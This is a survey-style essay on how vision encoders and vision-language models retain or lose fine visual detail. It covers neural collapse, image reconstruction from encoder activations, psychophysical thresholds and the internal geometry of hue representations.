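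A network that cannot be precise everywhere does best to concentrate its precision near the boundary. Under one constraint that Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal analyse, the best solution makes F_code equal to F_cat. The smallest hue difference a reader can detect is proportional to 1/√F_code, so in this example it would be about five times smaller at the boundary than at the clearly green hue. Other constraints give other solutions, but F_code still rises with F_cat. The representation therefore stretches hues near the boundary and compresses those well inside each category.

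To illustrate this, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and made a series of 31 images that gradually turned a 4 into a 9. After training, the network's last hidden layer was most sensitive to changes near the point where its answer switched from 4 to 9. Other researchers have measured similar warping for colour and number. When one category varies more than the other, the theory predicts that the peak in sensitivity will be slightly inside the more variable category rather than exactly on the boundary.

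The formula applies to wide layers with little noise and few relevant features, and it assumes that the network has learned from the full distribution of data rather than a finite sample. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal expect the general pattern to hold beyond these conditions, but they have not proved it.

Even where the formula holds, it does not imply that a network will erase differences within a category. With two categories, only one direction of change at any point affects the category probabilities. Keeping detail in the other directions, which might include a patch's texture, neither reduces nor increases the training penalty. The *information bottleneck* method rewards a network for discarding input information that does not help predict the category. Ordinary cross-entropy has no such reward, so whether a network discards the detail depends on its design, its noise and how it learns.

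### Neural collapse

Another line of research seems to predict that the detail will vanish. Papyan and colleagues discovered in 2020 that classifiers often show *neural collapse* if training continues after they stop making errors on the training examples (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023, *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*). In the last layer before the output, the activations for all training examples with the same label converge towards a single point, and these points become equally far apart. A network with separate labels for cats, dogs and trucks would then represent cats as no more similar to dogs than to trucks.

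A standard measure of the first effect compares the spread within categories to the spread between them:

NC₁ = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†).

C is the number of categories, Σ_W describes how examples vary around their own category's average, and Σ_B describes how those averages vary around the overall average. The dagger marks a generalized matrix inverse, used here in place of division, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the result. If NC₁ reached exactly zero, every training example in a category would have the same activation, so that layer would not distinguish between shades among the training examples labeled "blue".

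Several mathematicians have proved that collapse must occur in simplified models of training. But these models assume that training can set each example's last-layer activation freely, whatever the example looks like. Because the proofs don't take the content of the pictures into account, they cannot show whether similarities among real pictures would still affect the activations.

NC₁ is also a ratio, so it can be tiny even when differences remain within a category. If the averages of two categories lie 100 units apart and the examples in each vary by about 1 unit, NC₁ will be well below a thousandth, and a plot of the whole layer will show two dots. But the one-unit differences might still separate the examples in each dot into two distinct groups.

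### Recovering ten classes from five labels

Yang and colleagues tested for such hidden groups with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes into five arbitrary pairs: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, using only the five merged labels, so an airplane and a dog had the same label.

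The researchers first confirmed neural collapse. The last-layer activations formed five tight clusters, as the theory predicts. They then measured the average squared distance between the activations for each pair of original classes. Members of the same original class remained closer together, even after the network had reached 100% accuracy on its training examples. If only the labels mattered, airplanes would have been as close to dogs, which shared their label, as to other airplanes. The original classes had also appeared early in training, before the merged labels pulled each pair together.

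To see how much of the original classification survived, Yang and colleagues used a procedure with several steps:

1. They took the last-layer activations for the training images and separated them by merged label.
2. Within each of the five groups, they used t-SNE, a method for mapping data into two dimensions, and then had a clustering algorithm divide the points into two clusters. Neither step used the original labels.
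3. They treated the resulting ten clusters as new labels and trained a linear classifier to predict them from the full activations.
4. They tested this classifier on new images, matching the clusters to the ten original classes in whichever way gave the highest accuracy.

The classifier identified the original class of more than 93% of the test images, close to the accuracy of the same kind of network trained on all ten labels from the start. A classifier given only the merged label, and guessing between its two classes, would have been right at most about half the time.

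The researchers helped the procedure by telling the clustering algorithm to look for two clusters in each group and by using the true classes to match clusters with names. Neither kind of help could have produced 93% accuracy if the activations had not separated the classes. The result was also not an artefact of t-SNE, which can make groups look more distinct than they are, because the final classifier used the original activations and the researchers tested it on images they had not used for clustering.

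The activations for airplanes and dogs still formed distinct groups after much longer training, with 1,000 passes through the training images. The groups could still collapse completely with even more training, but this result shows that the detail can survive any ordinary amount of training.

Yang and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, randomly splitting each CIFAR-10 class in two to give twenty labels. Early in training, the activations formed ten clusters rather than twenty. The random halves eventually separated, but traces of the original ten classes remained.

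A proof about a much simpler network, with one hidden layer and data from four well-separated clusters, offers a partial explanation. Two clusters share one label, and the other two share another. Under certain conditions on the data and the training, the hidden activations for examples from the same cluster end up much closer together than those for examples from different clusters with the same label. The network's units come to respond to the average features of each cluster. Clusters with the same label still have different features, so the network can learn to recognize each cluster separately and still give both the same answer.

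### How far coarse labels make representations coarse

The CIFAR-10 result depended partly on how different the merged classes were. Yang and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, using the dataset's official grouping of its hundred classes into twenty families of related things. In the "vehicles 1" family, the activations for bicycles and motorcycles overlapped but remained separate from those for buses, pickup trucks and trains. The activations for crabs and lobsters also overlapped. When the researchers grouped the hundred classes at random, the classes within each group were much easier to separate.

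Neighbouring shades of blue are similar to each other, as crabs and lobsters are. They also form a continuous range, so a clustering algorithm might find no groups among them even if the activations recorded every shade. Overlap in a t-SNE plot is weak evidence that the activations have lost this detail, because another method of reading them might recover it. Mutual information is a weak measure of grain for the same reason. A probe trained to identify shades from the activations would be a better test.

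The network's design also matters. Yang and colleagues found hidden groups in ResNet and DenseNet but not in the older VGG, and some training settings produced clearer groups than others. Coarse labels can therefore produce coarse representations, but they do not always do so.

Neural collapse is also a finding about the last layer of classifiers that have stopped making errors on their training examples. A vision-language model learns from varied captions and answers rather than a handful of labels, and training usually stops before its image encoder fits every example perfectly. Its activations are therefore less likely to collapse than those of the five-label network.

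The prediction holds only for the size of fine-grained differences and how easily they can be decoded. Training on coarse categories tends to make differences within a category small relative to differences between categories, especially in late layers. A linear probe can compensate by giving the small differences large weights, but a decoder that is noisy or rounds its inputs may miss them. Later parts of the same model may also fail to respond to them if doing so did not help reduce the training loss.

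The five-label network is a simple case of detail that is present but does not affect the answer. Its last layer separates airplanes from dogs, but both have the same correct label, and the network has no output that could distinguish them. A limited set of outputs cannot explain why a vision-language model gives a coarse answer when someone asks for detail that its activations contain.

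## Reconstruction experiments: what vision encoders retain

The five-label network distinguished airplanes from dogs although its training did not require it to. Large vision encoders may keep many other details that nobody has thought to probe for. Researchers can look for all of them at once by *feature inversion*, rebuilding a picture from the activations it produced. If the rebuilt picture contains a detail from the original that could not have been guessed, the activations must have contained that detail.

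### Rebuilding a picture from its activations

In 2015, Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi inverted networks by starting with arbitrary pixels and adjusting them until the network's activations matched those of the original picture. This takes many steps for every picture, so in 2016 Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox trained a second network, a *decoder*, to reconstruct the picture in one pass. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) describes a method that trains a separate decoder for each layer of interest, so that comparing the reconstructions reveals where detail disappears.

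Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, applied the method to modern encoders:

1. They froze an encoder, meaning that they fixed its weights, and ran 115,000 photographs of everyday scenes through it.
2. They trained a decoder to turn the last layer's activations back into the photographs. If i is a photograph, E the encoder and R the decoder, training minimized the average of ‖i − R(E(i))‖², the squared error in the pixels.
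3. They ran new photographs through the encoder and the decoder and compared the results with the originals.

The encoder has to stay frozen, because otherwise it would learn to keep details it normally discards. An encoder such as CLIP's outputs at least as many numbers as the picture has colour values, so the number of activations does not prevent a good reconstruction.

### Scoring the result

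The usual score for pixel error is the *peak signal-to-noise ratio*, or PSNR, in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared error of the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. At 20 dB the typical error is about 25 steps on that scale, at 30 dB about 8, and at 40 dB between 2 and 3. PSNR averages over the whole picture, so it does not measure grain for colour. A decoder could get every flat wall right and every patch of grass wrong, or the reverse, and receive the same score.

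Another measure, SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions and equals 1 for identical pictures. A third, rFID, compares the set of reconstructions with the set of originals, using the statistics of another network's activations. Low values mean that the reconstructions, as a group, resemble the originals. But rFID does not pair each reconstruction with its own original, so shuffling the reconstructions would not change it.

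### The trade-off between detail and categories

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, tested the layers of SigLIP 2, a Google encoder that, like CLIP, learned partly by matching images with text. At layer 0, a linear probe could pick the correct one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories for only 12.8% of pictures, but a decoder could rebuild the pictures with a PSNR of 29.6 dB. By layer 26, the probe's accuracy rose to 86.3% and PSNR fell to 20.9 dB, which means the typical pixel error grew from about 8 steps to about 23.

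*UniSpace* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a smaller version of SigLIP 2. Accuracy rose with depth from 0.93% to 81.29%, while PSNR fell from 39.29 dB at the patch embedding, the learned matrix that first turns each patch into a vector, to 20.96 dB at the last layer. The later layers make information about the category more usable without adding to it, and the picture becomes harder to rebuild.

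This might happen because the encoder's blocks (its layers of attention and small networks) cannot carry fine detail and recognizable categories through so many steps. Yan and colleagues tested whether the blocks can carry the detail. They replaced SigLIP 2's patch embedding with a random matrix, left the later blocks unchanged, and trained the same kind of decoder at several depths. If the blocks could not carry pixel-level detail, a different input matrix should not improve the reconstructions.

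The random matrix did make the last layer easier to invert. At the patch embedding, the two versions were almost equal, at 39.29 dB for the original matrix and 39.68 dB for the random one. At the last layer, the random version reached 24.66 dB and the original only 20.96 dB, so the random matrix cut the squared error by more than half. Yan and colleagues' explanation is that each block adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, so the original input can in principle pass through every block. They suggest that the blocks' responses to patterns they learned from ordinary input gradually obscure the detail, and that random input triggers fewer of these responses.

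The explanation is plausible, but the control doesn't fully establish it. The blocks still lost 15 dB with the random matrix, and the encoder could no longer recognize anything. The size of the vectors could also matter. If the random matrix produces larger vectors than the trained one, what the blocks add will change them proportionally less, even if the blocks respond as usual.

A follow-up gives stronger evidence that the blocks can carry detail. Yan and colleagues trained a second patch embedding for reconstruction and sent each picture through the same frozen blocks twice, once with each embedding. They compressed the second set of vectors to 128 numbers per patch and gave the decoder both sets. PSNR reached 29.64 dB, compared with 19.35 dB for a decoder given only SigLIP 2's ordinary output. Because the blocks were frozen, the poor reconstructions from ordinary SigLIP 2 do not reflect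 a fixed limit on what its blocks can transmit.

Detail missing from the last layer is still available earlier in the encoder. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used DINOv3-L, a 24-layer encoder from Meta. They gave the decoder the sum of the last 23 layers' activations, which is no larger than a single layer's, instead of the last layer's activations alone. PSNR rose from 18.93 to 27.03 dB, while the accuracy of a linear probe for categories barely changed, from 85.39% to 85.24%. A language model connected only to the last layer therefore receives much less detail than the encoder computes. A design like Qwen3-VL's, which also passes on features from earlier layers, might recover some of it.

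### Background colours, lettering and texture

Much of this work comes from engineers who want to generate pictures. An *autoencoder* is a pair of networks, an encoder that turns an image into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from it. Image generators usually work on these codes. In a *representation autoencoder*, engineers freeze an encoder already trained to understand images and train only a new decoder. If the encoder loses details, the generated pictures are worse, so engineers have looked closely at which details are lost.

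Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DecQ*, reconstructed photographs from DINOv2, a Meta encoder trained on images without captions. The reconstructions had shifted background colours, poor lettering and missing fine textures. To recover these details, the researchers added eight trainable vectors that use attention to collect information from layers 0, 3, 6 and 9. Information flows only from the encoder to the new vectors, so the encoder's activations don't change. The added vectors raised the reconstructions' PSNR from 19.13 to 22.76 dB.

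The new vectors improved reconstruction more when they drew on the encoder's early layers than on its late ones. In a separate series of runs where PSNR started at 19.61 dB, using the first four layers raised it to 23.47 dB, while using the last four raised it only to 20.72 dB. Wang and colleagues also used each kind of vector to find the most similar pictures. The encoder's ordinary output matched pictures with the same kind of subject, whereas the new vectors matched pictures with similar colours, including similar backgrounds.

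The likely cause is how these encoders are trained. DINOv2 is trained to produce similar outputs for different crops and recoloured versions of the same photograph, which encourages it to ignore exact colour. *IDEAL* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why the deep layers of such encoders respond weakly to colour, texture and local structure. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) adds a small six-layer encoder trained only to learn the low-level information that DINOv3's output lacks.

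### Which encoders keep more

Allakhverdov and colleagues compared SigLIP with SigLIP 2 because the two have the same architecture. SigLIP was trained only to match images with text. SigLIP 2 was also trained to write captions, fill in hidden parts of an image and give consistent outputs for different views of it. Images reconstructed from SigLIP 2's features were closer to the originals at all four resolutions tested, from 224 to 512 pixels. The additional image tasks are a more likely reason than the change from English to multilingual training text, which would not obviously help a decoder recover pixels.

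Allakhverdov and colleagues scored each reconstruction by running it and the original image through CLIP or SigLIP 2 and measuring the similarity of the outputs. If CLIP does not encode a difference in shade, a CLIP score will not fall when a decoder gets the shade wrong.

They also tested several CLIP models, DINOv2, InternViT and SAM, which was trained to outline objects. Encoders trained on image tasks tended to do better than those trained only to match images with text, and higher resolution also helped. These two advantages are hard to separate here because SAM took in images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and produced 4,096 vectors for each, while DINOv2 produced 1,369 and the CLIP models produced 196.

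*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) holds more of this constant by comparing three encoders of similar size. MAE, which learned by filling in hidden patches of images, had the best (lowest) rFID at 0.16, followed by DINOv2 at 0.49 and SigLIP 2 at 0.53. MAE also had the lowest linear-probe classification accuracy, at 68.0%, compared with 79.1% for SigLIP 2 and 84.5% for DINOv2. The trade-off between detail and category information thus appears between encoders as well as between layers.

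Neither DINOv2 nor SigLIP 2 is clearly better for reconstruction. In Wang and colleagues' runs, DINOv2 had the better rFID (0.67 against 0.73), but SigLIP 2 had the better PSNR (19.92 dB against 19.61 dB).

### Changing colours inside the encoder

A decoder can also reveal how an encoder arranges colour. Allakhverdov and colleagues took 1,024 photographs, swapped the red and blue values of every pixel, and ran both versions through SigLIP 2. They then computed a single matrix, Q, to map each patch's original vector as closely as possible to its colour-swapped one. Swapping red and blue twice restores the picture, so they required that applying Q twice restore the original vector (Q² = I). They also required Q to preserve the lengths of vectors.

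The researchers applied Q to the activations of new photographs and decoded the result. The reconstructions were nearly identical to those from photographs whose colours they had actually swapped. The requirements on Q did not create this effect. When the researchers dropped those requirements and fitted the best linear map, the new map still mostly preserved some directions in activation space and reversed others, as a swap should.

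In another test, the researchers fitted a matrix that reduces the blue in a picture by a tenth. Applying it 12 times should leave about 28% of the blue (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28), and the reconstructions did lose their blue step by step. This suggests that the activations encode how much of a colour is present, not just names such as "blue". However, the researchers judged the results by eye and did not measure the smallest difference in shade that survives.

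The swapped pictures are also evidence that the colours come from the activations. The decoder was trained only on ordinary photographs, so if it had given every object its usual colour instead of using the encoder's activations, it would have tended to undo the swap.

### How much noise the detail survives

Rounding or noise would easily erase a detail that exists only in a late decimal place. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) tested how robustly networks store pictures. They recorded the activations for 64 ImageNet photographs, added random noise at ten strengths, and searched for the picture whose activations best matched the noisy ones. They measured the damage by *correlation distance*, which is 1 minus the correlation between the original and noisy activations.

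In the lower layers of VGG19, an older image classifier, activations could be damaged up to a distance of 0.7 and still yield a picture within 0.1 of the original on the same measure. At a distance of 0.7, the damaged activations have a correlation of only 0.3 with the originals, so the added noise has about ten times the variance of the activations themselves. Lower and middle layers of DINOv2 and lower layers of CLIP gave similar results, but deeper layers tolerated less damage.

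Onoo and colleagues attribute this robustness to redundancy. In a toy model, 100 artificial neurons jointly record one position on a line, each responding most strongly to a different place. Noise affects all of them, but the overall pattern still indicates the right position. A layer with many thousands of numbers can store the contents of a photograph in the same way.

However, redundancy protects large features better than small ones. A picture can stay within 0.1 of the original even if every wall in it is a slightly different blue, because such a change barely affects correlation across the whole picture. Onoo and colleagues found the same overall trends with PSNR, SSIM and other measures, but these are also averages over the picture. The result rules out the idea that early layers store pictures only in decimal places that noise easily destroys, but it doesn't show how well the differences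 between neighbouring shades survive the noise.

The method also failed completely at every layer on pictures made of random pixels. Recovery therefore depends on regularities that natural photographs share. Some of these may come from the search, because Onoo and colleagues usually constrained it to favour natural-looking pictures, although their main findings held without this constraint.

### When the decoder invents the detail

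A decoder learns what photographs usually look like, so it can produce convincing detail that the activations do not contain. Its training can encourage this. Zheng and colleagues trained theirs partly on pixel error and partly on an *adversarial loss*, which rewards a decoder when a second network classifies its output as a real photograph. Suppose the activations encode that a wall is brick but not where each brick lies. Squared error alone favours a blurred average of all the possible walls, while the adversarial loss favours sharp bricks, even if they are in the wrong places.

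Zheng and colleagues concluded from their rFID scores that frozen encoders preserve enough low-level detail to match or beat SD-VAE, a widely used autoencoder trained specifically to rebuild images. Results that Yan and colleagues collected for the same type of system show why that conclusion depends on the score:

| What the decoder receives | PSNR (dB, higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | rFID (lower is better) |
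|---|---|---|---|
| Codes from SD-VAE XL | 27.37 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Output of frozen SigLIP 2 | 19.35 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Output of frozen DINOv2 | 18.86 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| SigLIP 2 with a second patch embedding | 29.64 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| DINOv2 with a second patch embedding | 30.84 | 0.90 | 0.14 |

The frozen encoders beat SD-VAE XL on rFID, but their reconstructions have six to seven times its squared error. They look like real photographs but match the input photographs less closely. Part of the extra error comes from the decoder's training, since sharp details in the wrong places, such as misplaced bricks, can produce more squared error than a blur. Even so, a low rFID is poor evidence that the encoder kept the detail.

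Allakhverdov and colleagues fitted a matrix that turns the activations for grey photographs into those for the same photographs in colour, then applied it to the activations for new grey photographs. The decoded pictures had plausible colours for skin, grass, trees and sky, although none of those colours was in the input. A green lawn in a reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the activations encoded the green of that lawn. An unusual colour, such as one produced by swapping red and blue, is much better evidence.

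Neuroscientists face a more extreme version of this problem when they use image generators to reconstruct what people saw from their brain activity. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) traced much of the apparent success of recent methods to test pictures that resembled the training pictures and to generators that invented details. If the brain signal reveals only that someone saw an airplane, the generator can still draw a sharp one, so a realistic picture is not evidence that the signal contained anything beyond the category, as *Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues. The review *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) reports that researchers have even obtained convincing pictures from randomized brain data by generating many and keeping the best.

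The review recommends two checks that would also suit vision encoders. The first is to feed the decoder a signal with no information, since anything that still looks right must come from the decoder. The second is to give the generator a picture's true features. If it cannot reproduce the picture, the generator is limiting the result. For an encoder, researchers could also change one detail that is hard to guess, such as the shade of a painted wall, and check whether the reconstruction changes to match. If the decoder were filling in the colour without information from the encoder, the wall would be the same shade in both reconstructions.

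Reconstruction can also underestimate what an encoder keeps. Tong and colleagues warn that their figures depend on the decoder's training images, and that more or better-chosen images can reduce the apparent loss. Singh and colleagues got better reconstructions this way without changing the encoder. Zheng and colleagues improved rFID from 0.58 to 0.49 by using a larger decoder, but rFID does not distinguish between recovering more detail from the activations and filling in missing detail more plausibly.

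### Recovering a detail and using it

A faithful reconstruction shows that a detail is present in the encoder's activations, but not that a language model can use it. Yan and colleagues' decoder has 28 layers and was trained only to recover pixels. A language model receives the same activations through a small projector and is trained to produce text, so it may never learn to extract the details that the decoder can.

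How activations arrange information also affects what a later network can do with it. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) examined why image generators often perform worse when their codes include detail from an encoder's early layers. When the researchers kept the encoded information fixed and changed only how the generator and decoder handled it, much of the loss in performance disappeared, so the difficulty had come largely from how the information was arranged rather than from the detail itself.

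Yan and colleagues also connected their enriched version of SigLIP 2 to a language model, using LLaVA's training recipe. The enrichment had raised reconstruction PSNR by about 10 dB, but the average score on a set of standard image-understanding tests rose only from 63.39 to 64.37. Few questions on such tests depend on an exact shade or texture, so the small gain does not show that the language model failed to use the new detail. Testing that would require questions that cannot be answered without the detail.

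## Discrimination thresholds and the geometry of colour

Reconstruction scores average over a whole picture, so they don't show how different two shades must be before an encoder separates them. Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to perception, has measured such thresholds in people since the nineteenth century. Researchers now apply its methods to neural networks.

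### Thresholds and sensitivity

Suppose an experimenter repeatedly shows someone two blue patches and asks which is darker. When the patches differ by 1 step in pixel value, the person is right 57% of the time, slightly better than guessing. At 2 steps they are right 63% of the time, at 4 steps 75% and at 8 steps 91%. A curve through these points is a *psychometric function*. It gives the probability of a correct response at each size of difference.

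The *just-noticeable difference*, or JND, is the difference at which the curve reaches a chosen level. With two possible answers, this level is usually 75%, halfway between guessing and perfect performance, so this person's JND is 4 steps. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) applies the same definition to people and to a network trained to judge which of two images shows the stronger correlation, and finds that their thresholds agree closely.

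Percentages can mislead when the question is "Are these patches different?", because some people say "different" more readily than others. Suppose Ann says it for 84% of the pairs that differ and 16% of the identical pairs, while Ben says it for 98% and 50%. Ben catches more of the real differences but also raises many more false alarms. The *sensitivity index*, d′, takes both rates into account:

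d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Ann's d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2, and Ben's is about 2 − 0 = 2. They are equally sensitive, and Ben is just more willing to say "different". In the task of choosing the darker patch, 75% correct corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95 if the person has no bias.

### From noisy people to noiseless networks

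People's answers vary from trial to trial partly because their nervous systems are noisy. A network normally computes the same activations each time it receives the same image, so repeating a trial adds no new information. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, address this problem by making many images that share the relevant difference but vary in irrelevant ways, such as the exact position of each element.

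They gave such images to Qwen 2.5 7B, an open vision-language model, in tasks on contrast, size and shape. Its choices followed smooth psychometric curves. In the size task, the model was biased against answering "below". According to the fitted curve, it would choose that answer only about 12.5% of the time when the two circles were equal. Accuracy alone would have mixed this bias with the model's sensitivity, but the curve separates them because a bias shifts it sideways and a change in sensitivity alters its steepness.

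Kumaran and colleagues also compared the scores the model gave to the two possible answers. Among equally difficult trials, the model was more likely to be right when the gap between the scores was larger. The scores therefore contain graded evidence about the picture, which a one-word answer leaves out.

Researchers who can read a network's activations don't have to ask it anything. They can treat the distance between the activations for two images as the difference that the network perceives. But distance is not the same as sensitivity. Suppose two blues have average values of 3.0 and 3.2 along some direction in activation space, and that images of the same blue vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then

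d′ = (3.2 − 3.0) / 0.1 = 2.

If the standard deviation is 0.4, d′ falls to 0.5, even though the distance between the averages is unchanged. Distances alone can show which differences a network represents as larger, but not which ones a later stage could detect reliably.

### Contrast detection in 45 vision models

Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, used distances to compare 45 models with human vision on nine tests. The models included versions of DINOv2, SAM and OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP. In a typical detection test, one image was plain grey and the other contained faint stripes. The researchers measured the angle between the two activation vectors, F_T and F_R, as a fraction of a half-turn:

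S = (1/π) arccos[F_T · F_R / (‖F_T‖ ‖F_R‖)].

S is 0 when the vectors point the same way. People detect stripes of medium width at lower contrast than very broad or very narrow ones. If a network had the same limits, all the patterns people can only just see would produce roughly the same S. The researchers had to let the models accept fractional pixel values, because the steps in an ordinary 8-bit image are often larger than the smallest contrasts people can detect.

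None of the models followed the human detection curve. DINOv2 and the Stable Diffusion autoencoder were most sensitive to stripes of medium width, as people are, but OpenCLIP and SAM-2 responded irregularly. In dim images, the models' sensitivity also fell faster than people's does.

The best models came closer to human vision on patterns that are easy to see. In *contrast masking*, a strong background pattern makes a faint one harder to detect, and the responses of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP changed with background strength much as people's thresholds do. Both models also showed partial *contrast constancy*, in which clearly visible stripes seem equally strong whatever their width. Cai and colleagues suggest that networks learn more about overlapping visible patterns because these are common in photographs, while barely visible patterns on blank backgrounds are rare.

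The researchers tried several measures of distance and kept the one that agreed best with the human data, which may slightly overstate how well the models match people. Their detection scores compare the pattern of sensitivity, not its absolute level, so a low score doesn't mean that a model's thresholds are higher than a person's. However, some models showed no difference at all for most patterns near the human threshold.

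Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, object that distance between activations may be an unnatural measure for the model. They instead asked vision-language models, in 25 different wordings, whether an image contained a pattern, and took the threshold to be the contrast at which half of a model's answers were "yes". Qwen2.5-VL-3B came closest to the shape of the human sensitivity curve, with a correlation of 0.86, and LLaVA-1.5 came closest to its absolute level. No model matched both, and some models' answers changed considerably with the wording.

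These thresholds also depend on how readily a model responds "yes". Hernández-Cámara and colleagues fitted the curve P(c) = 1 − exp[−(c/α)^β], where c is the contrast and α and β set the curve's position and steepness. P is zero at zero contrast, so the curve assumes that the model never responds "yes" to a blank image. Calculating d′ would require counting those false alarms.

### What current commercial models can tell apart

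Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, found that GPT-4o and other commercial models were much worse than people at comparing original pictures with distorted ones, missing changes that people notice easily.

Newer models do well on moderately small differences. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on new drawings of 25 illusions and on control drawings without the misleading parts. In some controls, one line was 10% longer, one disc 10% larger or one grey 10% lighter. When asked which looked longer, larger or lighter in these controls, Sonnet was right 99% of the time when it answered directly and 100% when it could reason first. Haiku's scores were 77% and 100%.

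The controls also included equal pairs, which show roughly how often the models reported a difference that wasn't there. For the Müller-Lyer figure, where arrowheads normally make equal lines look unequal, the models answered "same" for nearly all equal pairs, so a habit of naming one side can't explain their success. They did worse on a vertical line beside a horizontal one, calling equal lines "same" only 57% of the time. Because Watanabe used only one size of difference, the results can't give a JND, but they suggest that it is below 10% for most of these figures, at least for Sonnet and for Haiku with reasoning.

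The models' answers to the illusions depended heavily on the question. They gave the illusory answer in at most 13% of cases when asked for the physical fact, but in 71% to 89% of cases when asked how the picture looked, even after the prompt had stated the truth. It is therefore unlikely that they gave illusory answers because they couldn't resolve the lines or greys. Some answers seem to have come from recognizing a famous figure. When Watanabe turned the shapes in the Kanizsa figure outwards, so that people would no longer see its illusory triangle, the models still reported a triangle at least 90% of the time.

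Models can also give graded answers. In *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding*, Yang and Chen (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 assign a number to one image and then a proportionate number to another. They fitted the answers with Stevens's power law, ψ = kI^α, where ψ is the estimate, I is the physical magnitude and k is a constant. When α is 1, doubling the length of a line doubles the estimate. For length, area and angle, α was between 0.985 and 1.001, and for lightness it was about 0.88.

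GPT-5.5 seemed to read single colour patches as hue angles in degrees, or as grey levels from 0 to 255, when it was given no legend or named colour scale. A model that names a patch "blue" may therefore be able to describe it much more specifically. But an α close to 1 doesn't establish a fine discrimination threshold, because α measures how estimates grow on average, not how widely they scatter.

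### Why similarities matter

A threshold concerns one pair of colours at a time, but researchers can also measure how all the colours relate to one another. One reason to do so comes from the study of consciousness. According to the *quality-space hypothesis*, how a sensory experience resembles other experiences is part of what it is like to have it. Red, for instance, seems more like orange than like green. Fleming and Shea's *Quality space computations for consciousness* compares this hypothesis with several theories of consciousness.

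In a modest version of the hypothesis, people experience only the similarities among things they are currently perceiving. In a stronger version, the whole range of possible experiences affects each one. If so, a flash of light would not look any particular colour to an animal that was incapable of having any other experience.

Researchers often study such a space with *representational similarity analysis*. They calculate how different people judge each pair of stimuli to be, calculate how different the patterns of neural activity are for each pair, and correlate the two sets of differences. The method doesn't require matching individual neurons to anything, so it works equally well on an artificial network's activations.

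This comparison can also show that two representations arrange the same colours differently, which a linear probe misses. Fleming and Shea describe findings that a linear decoder can recover colours from two areas of the visual cortex, V1 and V4, but that the similarities between activity patterns match perceived similarities only in V4. The comparison is informative for a network whether or not the network has experiences.

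### Human colour thresholds and vision encoders

In 1942, David MacAdam found that the colours people can't distinguish from a given colour form an ellipse on a standard colour chart, and that the ellipse's size and direction vary across the chart. In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) compared about 50 encoders with regions of this kind around 18 reference colours. For each reference, they sampled 500 nearby colours, half of them inside the human region, and picked the 250 whose activations were most similar to the reference's. They measured the overlap between these 250 and the 250 inside the human region by dividing the number of colours in both sets by the number in either. The best encoder scored about 0.22, so they conclude that encoders lack human-like thresholds.

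This score is hard to interpret. Picking 250 of the 500 colours at random would put about 125 inside the human region, giving a score of 125/375, or about 0.33. Every encoder scored lower, even though colours close to the reference should usually produce similar activations, so the calculation may have differed from the description. The test also always picks 250 colours, so it compares only the shape of the two regions and could not show whether an encoder's threshold was finer or coarser than a person's.

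The maps of similarity around each colour are more informative. They were stretched in a direction that varied with hue, as it does for people. In DINOv2 the stretching often followed the long axis of the human discrimination ellipse, while OpenCLIP's maps were smoother and more diffuse.

### The hue circle

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, measured how three open models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3, arrange hues internally. They took 100 evenly spaced hues from the HSV (hue, saturation, value) colour wheel. They computed a concept vector for each hue by averaging the visual tokens from images of that colour and subtracting the overall average.

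The vectors formed a continuous loop in hue order, but the spacing was uneven, and hues that people call green lay unusually close together. Similarity between vectors fell steadily as the hues moved further apart, up to about 90 degrees, then reached a minimum and rose again for some distant hues. The three models had almost the same arrangement, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 between them.

The arrangement is related to the models' answers. The researchers showed each model 4 to 12 labelled squares and asked which was most similar to a target colour. They measured the model's confidence as the score of its chosen answer minus the average score of the others. The similarities between concept vectors correlated with confidence at 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance on the HSV wheel. Each measure predicted the model's choice in roughly 70% of cases.

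Replacing one colour's vector with another's also changed the models' answers, and they named the new colour for 85% to 96% of real photographs. The models therefore use these directions, but the experiment covered only six broad colours, so it doesn't show that they use differences between neighbouring shades.

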